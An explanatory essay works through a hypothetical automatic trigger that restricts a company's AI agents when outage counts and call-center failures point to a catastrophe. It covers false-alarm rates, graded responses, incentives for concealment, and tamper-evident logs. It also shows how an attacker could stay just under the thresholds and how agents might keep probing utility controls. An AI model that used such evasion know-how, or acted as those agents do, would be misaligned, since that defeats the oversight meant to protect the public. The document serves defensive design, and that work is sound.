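Suppose a US company sells AI agents that operate its customers' computers, including computers at hospitals and electricity utilities. It wants a trigger that restricts the agents when they may be causing a catastrophe. No frontier AI service is known to have run such a trigger, so its error rates have to be guesses. The example starts from these assumptions:

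| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Catastrophes that the company's agents cause | One in ten years |
| Damage from one catastrophe | $10 billion |
| Chance that an indicator detects a catastrophe | 90 percent |
| Chance that an indicator trips falsely on a given day | 1 percent |
| The company's revenue | $20 million a day |
| Length of a full suspension | Three days |

The costs and probabilities further on are assumptions too, unless they come from a named source or a real event.

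### Choosing the indicators

A good indicator rarely moves without an AI cause, but how often it does depends on the place, the year and exactly what is measured. Connault's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* counts one US market-wide halt before 2020, and the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) covers four more in March 2020. The US market therefore had about one halt for every 1,600 trading days from the rule's introduction in 1988 to the end of that month. South Korea had about one for every 16 trading days in the first seven months of 2026.

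Grid indicators vary just as much. Robb (2026), in testimony for NERC, the grid reliability body, reports that winter storm Fern cut power to about a million people. The storm led to emergency alerts at the highest level, although operators did not have to cut off customers deliberately. A trigger tied to those alerts would have fired, but one set at two million households without power would not have, since a million people make up perhaps 400,000 households. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists no alerts at any level in western North America for that quarter.

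| | Deaths | Grid failures | Market falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months for an official count | Seconds for grid frequency, minutes for outage counts | Seconds |
| Link to AI | Unclear until someone investigates | Unclear at first, but engineers can trace which equipment failed | Very weak, since prices fall for many reasons |
| Cost to fake | High for death certificates, low for unchecked reports | Very high for a real blackout, low for a hacked data feed | Very high for a lasting fall in a broad index, low for a brief dip |
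| AI company's power to hide them | Can hide the AI's role but usually not the deaths | Can hide the AI's role but not the blackout | Almost none |
| Frequency without an AI cause | About 8,200 US deaths a day | Texas ordered emergency cuts four times from 1989 to 2021 | Five US halts from 1988 to March 2020 |

The outage count is the best of the three indicators because it is fast and its link to the AI can at least be traced. The example trigger trips when two million US households are without power. Deaths would come too late to serve as a second indicator, and share prices have too little to do with AI, so the company counts emergency call centers that cannot take calls, which is a faster sign that lives are in danger. It sets the threshold at fifty centers.

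Both indicators will miss dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) assessed ten AI incidents against eight criteria for when an incident needs an international response. They criticize California's SB 53 for treating the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may detect the theft but cannot see what the thieves do next. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate such a theft at once, along with any loss of the developer's control and any AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. The company in the example should likewise send these events straight to its staff.

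A trigger that waits for a single event is poorly suited to slow, widespread harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that counted them would fire either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of such harm, as banks do with fraud losses. Such a change would be a sensible reason for staff to review the service, but detecting it is too slow and uncertain to justify an automatic cutoff.

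### How many trips would be real

Ten years have about 3,650 days. With the outage count alone, the company can expect 36.5 false trips in that time, or between three and four a year. It can expect 0.9 real trips, because the trigger has a 90 percent chance of detecting the one catastrophe. The share of trips that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 36.5) ≈ 2.4 percent.

About 98 percent of trips are therefore false, even though the indicator is right on 99 percent of ordinary days. Better detection would hardly help, since only 2.7 percent of trips would be real even if the trigger caught every catastrophe. Halving the false-trip rate instead would nearly double the share of real trips, to 4.7 percent.

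If the two indicators' errors are independent, requiring both to trip together reduces the chance of a false trigger on a given day from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, or about one day in 27 years. It also reduces the detection rate from 90 percent to 81 percent.

| Rule | Catastrophes detected | False trips in ten years | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage count alone | 90% | 36.5 | 2.4% |
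| Either indicator | 99% | 72.6 | 1.3% |
| Both, with independent errors | 81% | 0.4 | 69% |
| Both, with storms affecting each | 81% | 11 | 7% |

The last row is the realistic one for these two indicators, because a hurricane that cuts power to two million households will probably knock out call centers too. If one such storm arrives each year, both indicators trip falsely on about 0.3 percent of days. That is 30 times the rate for independent errors, and it removes most of the benefit of the second indicator.

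The company could look for a pair of indicators that no ordinary disaster affects at the same time, such as power outages and share prices. But an AI-caused blackout might not move share prices much either, so this pair would probably detect far fewer than 81 percent of catastrophes.

Accepting either indicator has a similar weakness. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding monitors does not help against a danger that none of them can detect. If the agents poisoned a city's water without affecting power or phones, both indicators would miss it. The 99 percent in the table is valid only if the indicators have no such shared blind spots.

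Another option is to set a much higher outage threshold. Suppose this cuts false trips to 0.05 percent of days but detects only half of all catastrophes. About 21 percent of trips would then be real, three times the share for the two storm-prone indicators.

### Checking for a link to the AI

Gomez and colleagues begin their criteria with a question about AI's causal role, and they use levels of confidence instead of yes or no. After both indicators trip, the company could similarly search its logs for agents that were connected to the failing equipment. This falls far short of proving that AI caused the failure, but it can take minutes instead of weeks.

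Suppose 95 percent of real catastrophes pass this check and 10 percent of storms do. Over ten years the company can expect about 0.77 real trips and 1.1 false ones, so 41 percent of trips are real. One rough question about the AI improves the odds that a trip is real more than the second external indicator did. But it also makes the trigger depend on the company's own records, which the company may have reason to alter.

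These shares depend on the guess of one catastrophe in ten years. If the true rate is one in a hundred years, the shares fall to about 0.2 percent for the outage count alone, 0.7 percent for both indicators with storms, and 7 percent with the log check. Nobody knows the true rate, so the company cannot know how trustworthy its trigger is, even after measuring the false trips precisely.

### Matching the response to the odds

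A 2.4 percent chance of catastrophe is too low to justify shutting down a large service but may justify slowing it. As with stopping a train, each further step is worthwhile only if the share of real trips exceeds its extra cost divided by the extra damage it prevents. In the example, the costs include customers' lost work:

| Step | Extra cost per trip | Extra damage prevented | Share of real trips needed |
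|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents to a tenth of their normal speed | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| Remove their access to outside machines | $80 million | $2 billion | 4% |
| Suspend them and move work to a fallback | $500 million | $1 billion | 50% |

The outage count alone barely justifies the slowdown. If it tripped falsely on 1.3 percent of days instead of 1 percent, the slowdown would do more harm than good. The 7 percent probability from both indicators together justifies removing outside access. Adding the log check raises the probability to 41 percent, which is still too low for an automatic suspension, so the company leaves that decision to a duty officer. If nobody answers, the agents keep running without outside access.

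Suspension is justified only at such high odds because removing outside access has already prevented most of the avoidable damage. If a company's agents could do as much harm by giving advice, such as instructions for making a weapon, the same calculation might justify suspending them at much lower odds.

Reducing capability in steps makes false trips less disruptive, but the early steps may be too weak. An agent slowed to a tenth of its normal speed can still send one command that opens a dam. Customers might also run ten times as many agents to make up for the slowdown, so the limit has to apply to each customer's total activity.

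Software limits are vulnerable if an agent can change the software. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes limiting the hardware resources available to the model. The service must then either run more slowly at the same quality or switch to a weaker model to keep its speed. An outside authority could send the signal to start throttling, and the hardware would check it cryptographically because the AI or its users might try to block or intercept it. This check protects the signal from tampering, but a signal sent because of a false alarm would also pass.

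Isolating groups of agents from each other may achieve more than slowing them all. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, an outbreak keeps growing if each compromised agent compromises an average of 1.5 others. Splitting the agents into two isolated groups halves that average to 0.75, and an outbreak that starts with one agent then reaches four on average, including the first. With three groups, it reaches two. The model assumes that each agent is equally likely to infect any other, but even a roughly similar reduction would be valuable because customers could keep using the service, except for tasks that need agents from different groups.

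Every step also has to take effect in time. Nagaraj and Lee require that detecting the problem and reacting to it together take less time than the system needs to leave its safe range. If the outage feed updates every five minutes and the company needs two minutes to act, the slowdown can begin up to seven minutes after the threshold is passed. That could limit an attack that spreads from utility to utility over an afternoon, but it would not limit one that finishes in five minutes.

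### When an indicator becomes a target

The trigger's error rates may change once people know what it does. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy and described its origin in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970, he and colleagues at the Bank of England found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, people's incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this to argue that it could control the amount of money through interest rates, without directly limiting bank lending.

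The authorities lifted the limits in 1971. By 1973, the Bank's preferred measure of money, which included savings deposits that paid interest, had grown far faster than the relationship predicted, while a narrower measure remained stable. Goodhart saw the same pattern in other countries, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen. In 1975 he turned this into what he called a "jocular footnote". Goodhart's law, as it is usually stated, is that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone uses it to control something (Goodhart, 2006).

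The British episode does not fit Goodhart's law perfectly. Goodhart thought much of the breakdown came from banks competing for deposits after the limits ended, while critics blamed loose monetary policy. Neither explanation requires anyone to have manipulated the money figures. This makes the episode more worrying for an AI trigger, because an indicator can stop tracking what it is meant to detect even while every reading is accurate. Attackers who know the threshold might cut power to only 1.9 million households, or attack water systems instead. The company would still count outages correctly but would detect fewer than 90 percent of catastrophes.

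Campbell's law deals more directly with dishonesty. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In Chicago in the 1970s, he noted, people widely distrusted elections despite their elaborate safeguards but widely trusted the census, which had few. He thought the public was right, because votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while census figures had decided little.

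He also described police departments under pressure to solve more crimes. Some failed to record complaints they could not solve. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other break-ins, possibly including some they had not committed. The number of solved crimes rose without making the public safer.

A history of honest reporting is therefore weak evidence that an indicator will still be reported honestly once it is used as a trigger. Utilities have little reason to falsify outage counts today, but they might have one if a high count could disable the AI agents that run their billing and repairs.

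### China's death ceilings

Officials may manipulate a death count when their careers depend on it. In 2004, China gave each province ceilings for several categories of accidental death, and exceeding a ceiling would harm officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category, which suggests manipulation.

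Better safety would normally lower deaths without producing a break at exactly the official limit. Some of the pattern could still reflect fewer deaths, for example if officials close to the limit shut dangerous workplaces for the rest of the year. Fisman and Wang also found larger declines in accidental deaths where provinces gave city officials safety incentives. The program may therefore have both saved lives and corrupted the figures.

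An AI trigger set at ten deaths would create a similar ceiling. The company would gain the most from reclassifying a death when the count stood at nine, which is also when an accurate count would matter most.

### When hiding harm pays

The company can compare the cost of an honest report with the cost of concealment. Let *S* be its loss from a suspension, *H* the cost of hiding the harm, *q* the chance of discovery and *P* the penalty. Hiding pays when

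*S* > *H* + *qP*.

A three-day suspension costs the company $60 million in revenue. Suppose the company can hide the agents' role by deleting some logs, which costs $1 million, and faces a $100 million penalty if caught. Ten employees know, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one tells them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Concealment then has an expected cost of about $19 million, less than a third of the suspension's cost. If discovery would also bring the suspension, the expected cost of concealment rises to about $30 million, which is still less than the $60 million cost of the suspension.

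The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine would not change this. At $2 million a day, it would reach $60 million after 30 days of concealment. Even if discovery led to no suspension, the company would hide the harm unless it thought the chance of discovery was at least 98 percent.

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty, which would have to be about $323 million at an 18 percent chance of discovery. But a penalty that large would give a company that had already hidden something even more reason to keep hiding it, so companies that confess late should pay much less than those that are caught.

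Independent measurement makes concealment harder. The company can't change an outage count that utilities collect, but it controls the logs that link its agents to the outage. Tomašev and colleagues propose logs that an operator can only add to, with each entry cryptographically tied to the previous one so that later changes are detectable. If an outside body held copies, and having to forge them raised *H* to $50 million, concealment would cost about $68 million and would no longer pay. The company could still choose not to record something, and customers might object to an outsider holding records of their work.

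Starting with mild steps reduces *S* instead. Suppose an honest report usually leads only to a slowdown that costs the company $2 million, and one report in ten leads to suspension. The expected cost of reporting is then about $8 million, well below the $19 million cost of hiding. This works only if the company trusts officials to stop at the mild step when the evidence is weak. If officials suspend even one company over a minor report, the whole industry could stop reporting.

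Protecting employees who report raises *q*. If protection increased each employee's chance of speaking up from 2 to 10 percent, the chance of discovery would rise to 65 percent and concealment would cost about $66 million. But employees tend to have similar loyalties and fears, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent, and the chance of discovery would probably rise by less.

Gomez and colleagues also point to aviation, where international rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. At an AI company, a promise of no blame would not be enough to encourage reporting if every report also counted toward an automatic suspension. Near-miss reports should therefore go to investigators without counting toward the trigger. Investigators would get more information, but a company could label a serious incident a near miss, so someone outside the company has to check a sample of the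 reports.

### Deciding when full service returns

The company bases its reset rule on evidence about the agents, because a rule tied to the outage count would keep them restricted throughout a long storm repair. In the example, the slowdown ends after six hours unless the second indicator trips. Outside access returns after 24 hours if the log check finds no link to the outage, even if many households are still without power. A suspended service returns only after an engineer has found the fault and an independent reviewer has approved the repair.

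These rules shorten false trips, but they also let an attacker stay quiet for 24 hours and start again. The restrictions can also hide evidence the company needs. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a control system that keeps an AI agent within safe limits also hides signs that the agent is misbehaving, and they recommend monitoring what the agent attempts. If agents without outside access keep trying to reach a utility's control computers, the company should keep their access closed, even if everything else looks calm.

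Restarting in stages limits the damage if the company is wrong to restart. The company could restore access to 10 percent of the agents for an hour, then half, then all of them. A fault that does harm in proportion to the number of agents would do a tenth as much in the first hour as it would after a full restart. But a rare fault might not appear among the first 10 percent.

The company also needs a complete list of what it has stopped. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may have passed parts of its task to other agents, so stopping it safely means tracking those parts too. Without that list, a restart could repeat a payment that another agent had already made.

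Stock exchanges provide a model for learning from each trip. After the March 2020 halts, a proposal on file with the SEC would have required US exchanges to take part in industry-wide tests and to report on any market-wide halt within six months. With three or four false trips a year, an AI company would need to finish its reports much faster, or the trigger would trip again before the company learned what caused the last trip.

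### Staggering the shutdown

Stopping every agent at once could overload rival services and cause sudden swings in electricity demand, as happened when data centers in Virginia disconnected together. If the company runs 100,000 agents and 5,000 of them can control physical equipment, it could restrict those 5,000 immediately and the other 95,000 evenly over 30 minutes, or about 3,200 a minute.

The average agent in the larger group would then keep its access for another 15 minutes. If the dangerous agents are in that group, staggering prolongs the harm. If the company published the order, attackers would also know which agents to take over, and customers near the end of the queue might rush to finish risky work. The company can choose the order at random each time, but then customers cannot plan for it.

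Staggering works better for restoring service than for restricting it, because a delay in restoring service costs money but does not prolong an attack.

### Exempting emergency users

Exempting hospitals, repair crews and cyber defenders reduces the harm from a false trip and makes the trigger easier to defend politically. It also makes the exempt accounts an obvious target for attackers. If 1,000 accounts are exempt and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that at least one is under an attacker's control is 63 percent.

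The list of exempt accounts would probably grow, too. A food distributor could argue for an exemption because it keeps people alive, and a bank because it keeps the economy running. If most of the agents' dangerous work eventually happened under exempt accounts, the trigger would mainly restrict harmless customers.

Exempting functions is safer than exempting customers. A hospital could keep agents that read scans or answer nurses' questions, while its agents that change drug doses would move to a fallback, as other customers' agents would. Some users would still lose a function they need. A repair crew might depend on an agent to operate switches remotely, for example, so the company could allow such actions for an hour at a time if a person approved each one.

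Exempt activity should also stay in the records the company checks. When Gomez and colleagues tested an incident involving military AI targeting, existing legal exclusions removed it from consideration before anyone assessed the harm.

### A storm and an attack

In a trial run with a hurricane, the outage count passes two million at 3:00 p.m. and the agents slow down. At 3:40 the fiftieth call center fails, and the agents lose outside access. The log check shows no agents connected to the failing equipment, so the duty officer leaves the rest of the service running. Outside access returns the next afternoon. The trip costs $100 million and prevents no harm, and the company should expect about one like it a year.

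In a second run, an attacker uses a stolen account to turn the agents against several utilities, starting at 2:30 p.m. The count again passes two million at 3:00, and the agents lose outside access at 3:40, 70 minutes into the attack. The log check finds the stolen account at 4:00, and the duty officer suspends the service. The automatic steps have slowed the attacker an hour earlier, and removed outside access 20 minutes earlier, than waiting for someone to trace the attack would have.

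If the same attacker stops at 1.9 million households, neither automatic step takes effect. The log check never starts, because it runs only after both indicators are triggered. The company could run it continuously and let a suspicious result trigger restrictions on the agents involved, whatever the outage count. That internal check would be more useful against this attack than either external indicator.
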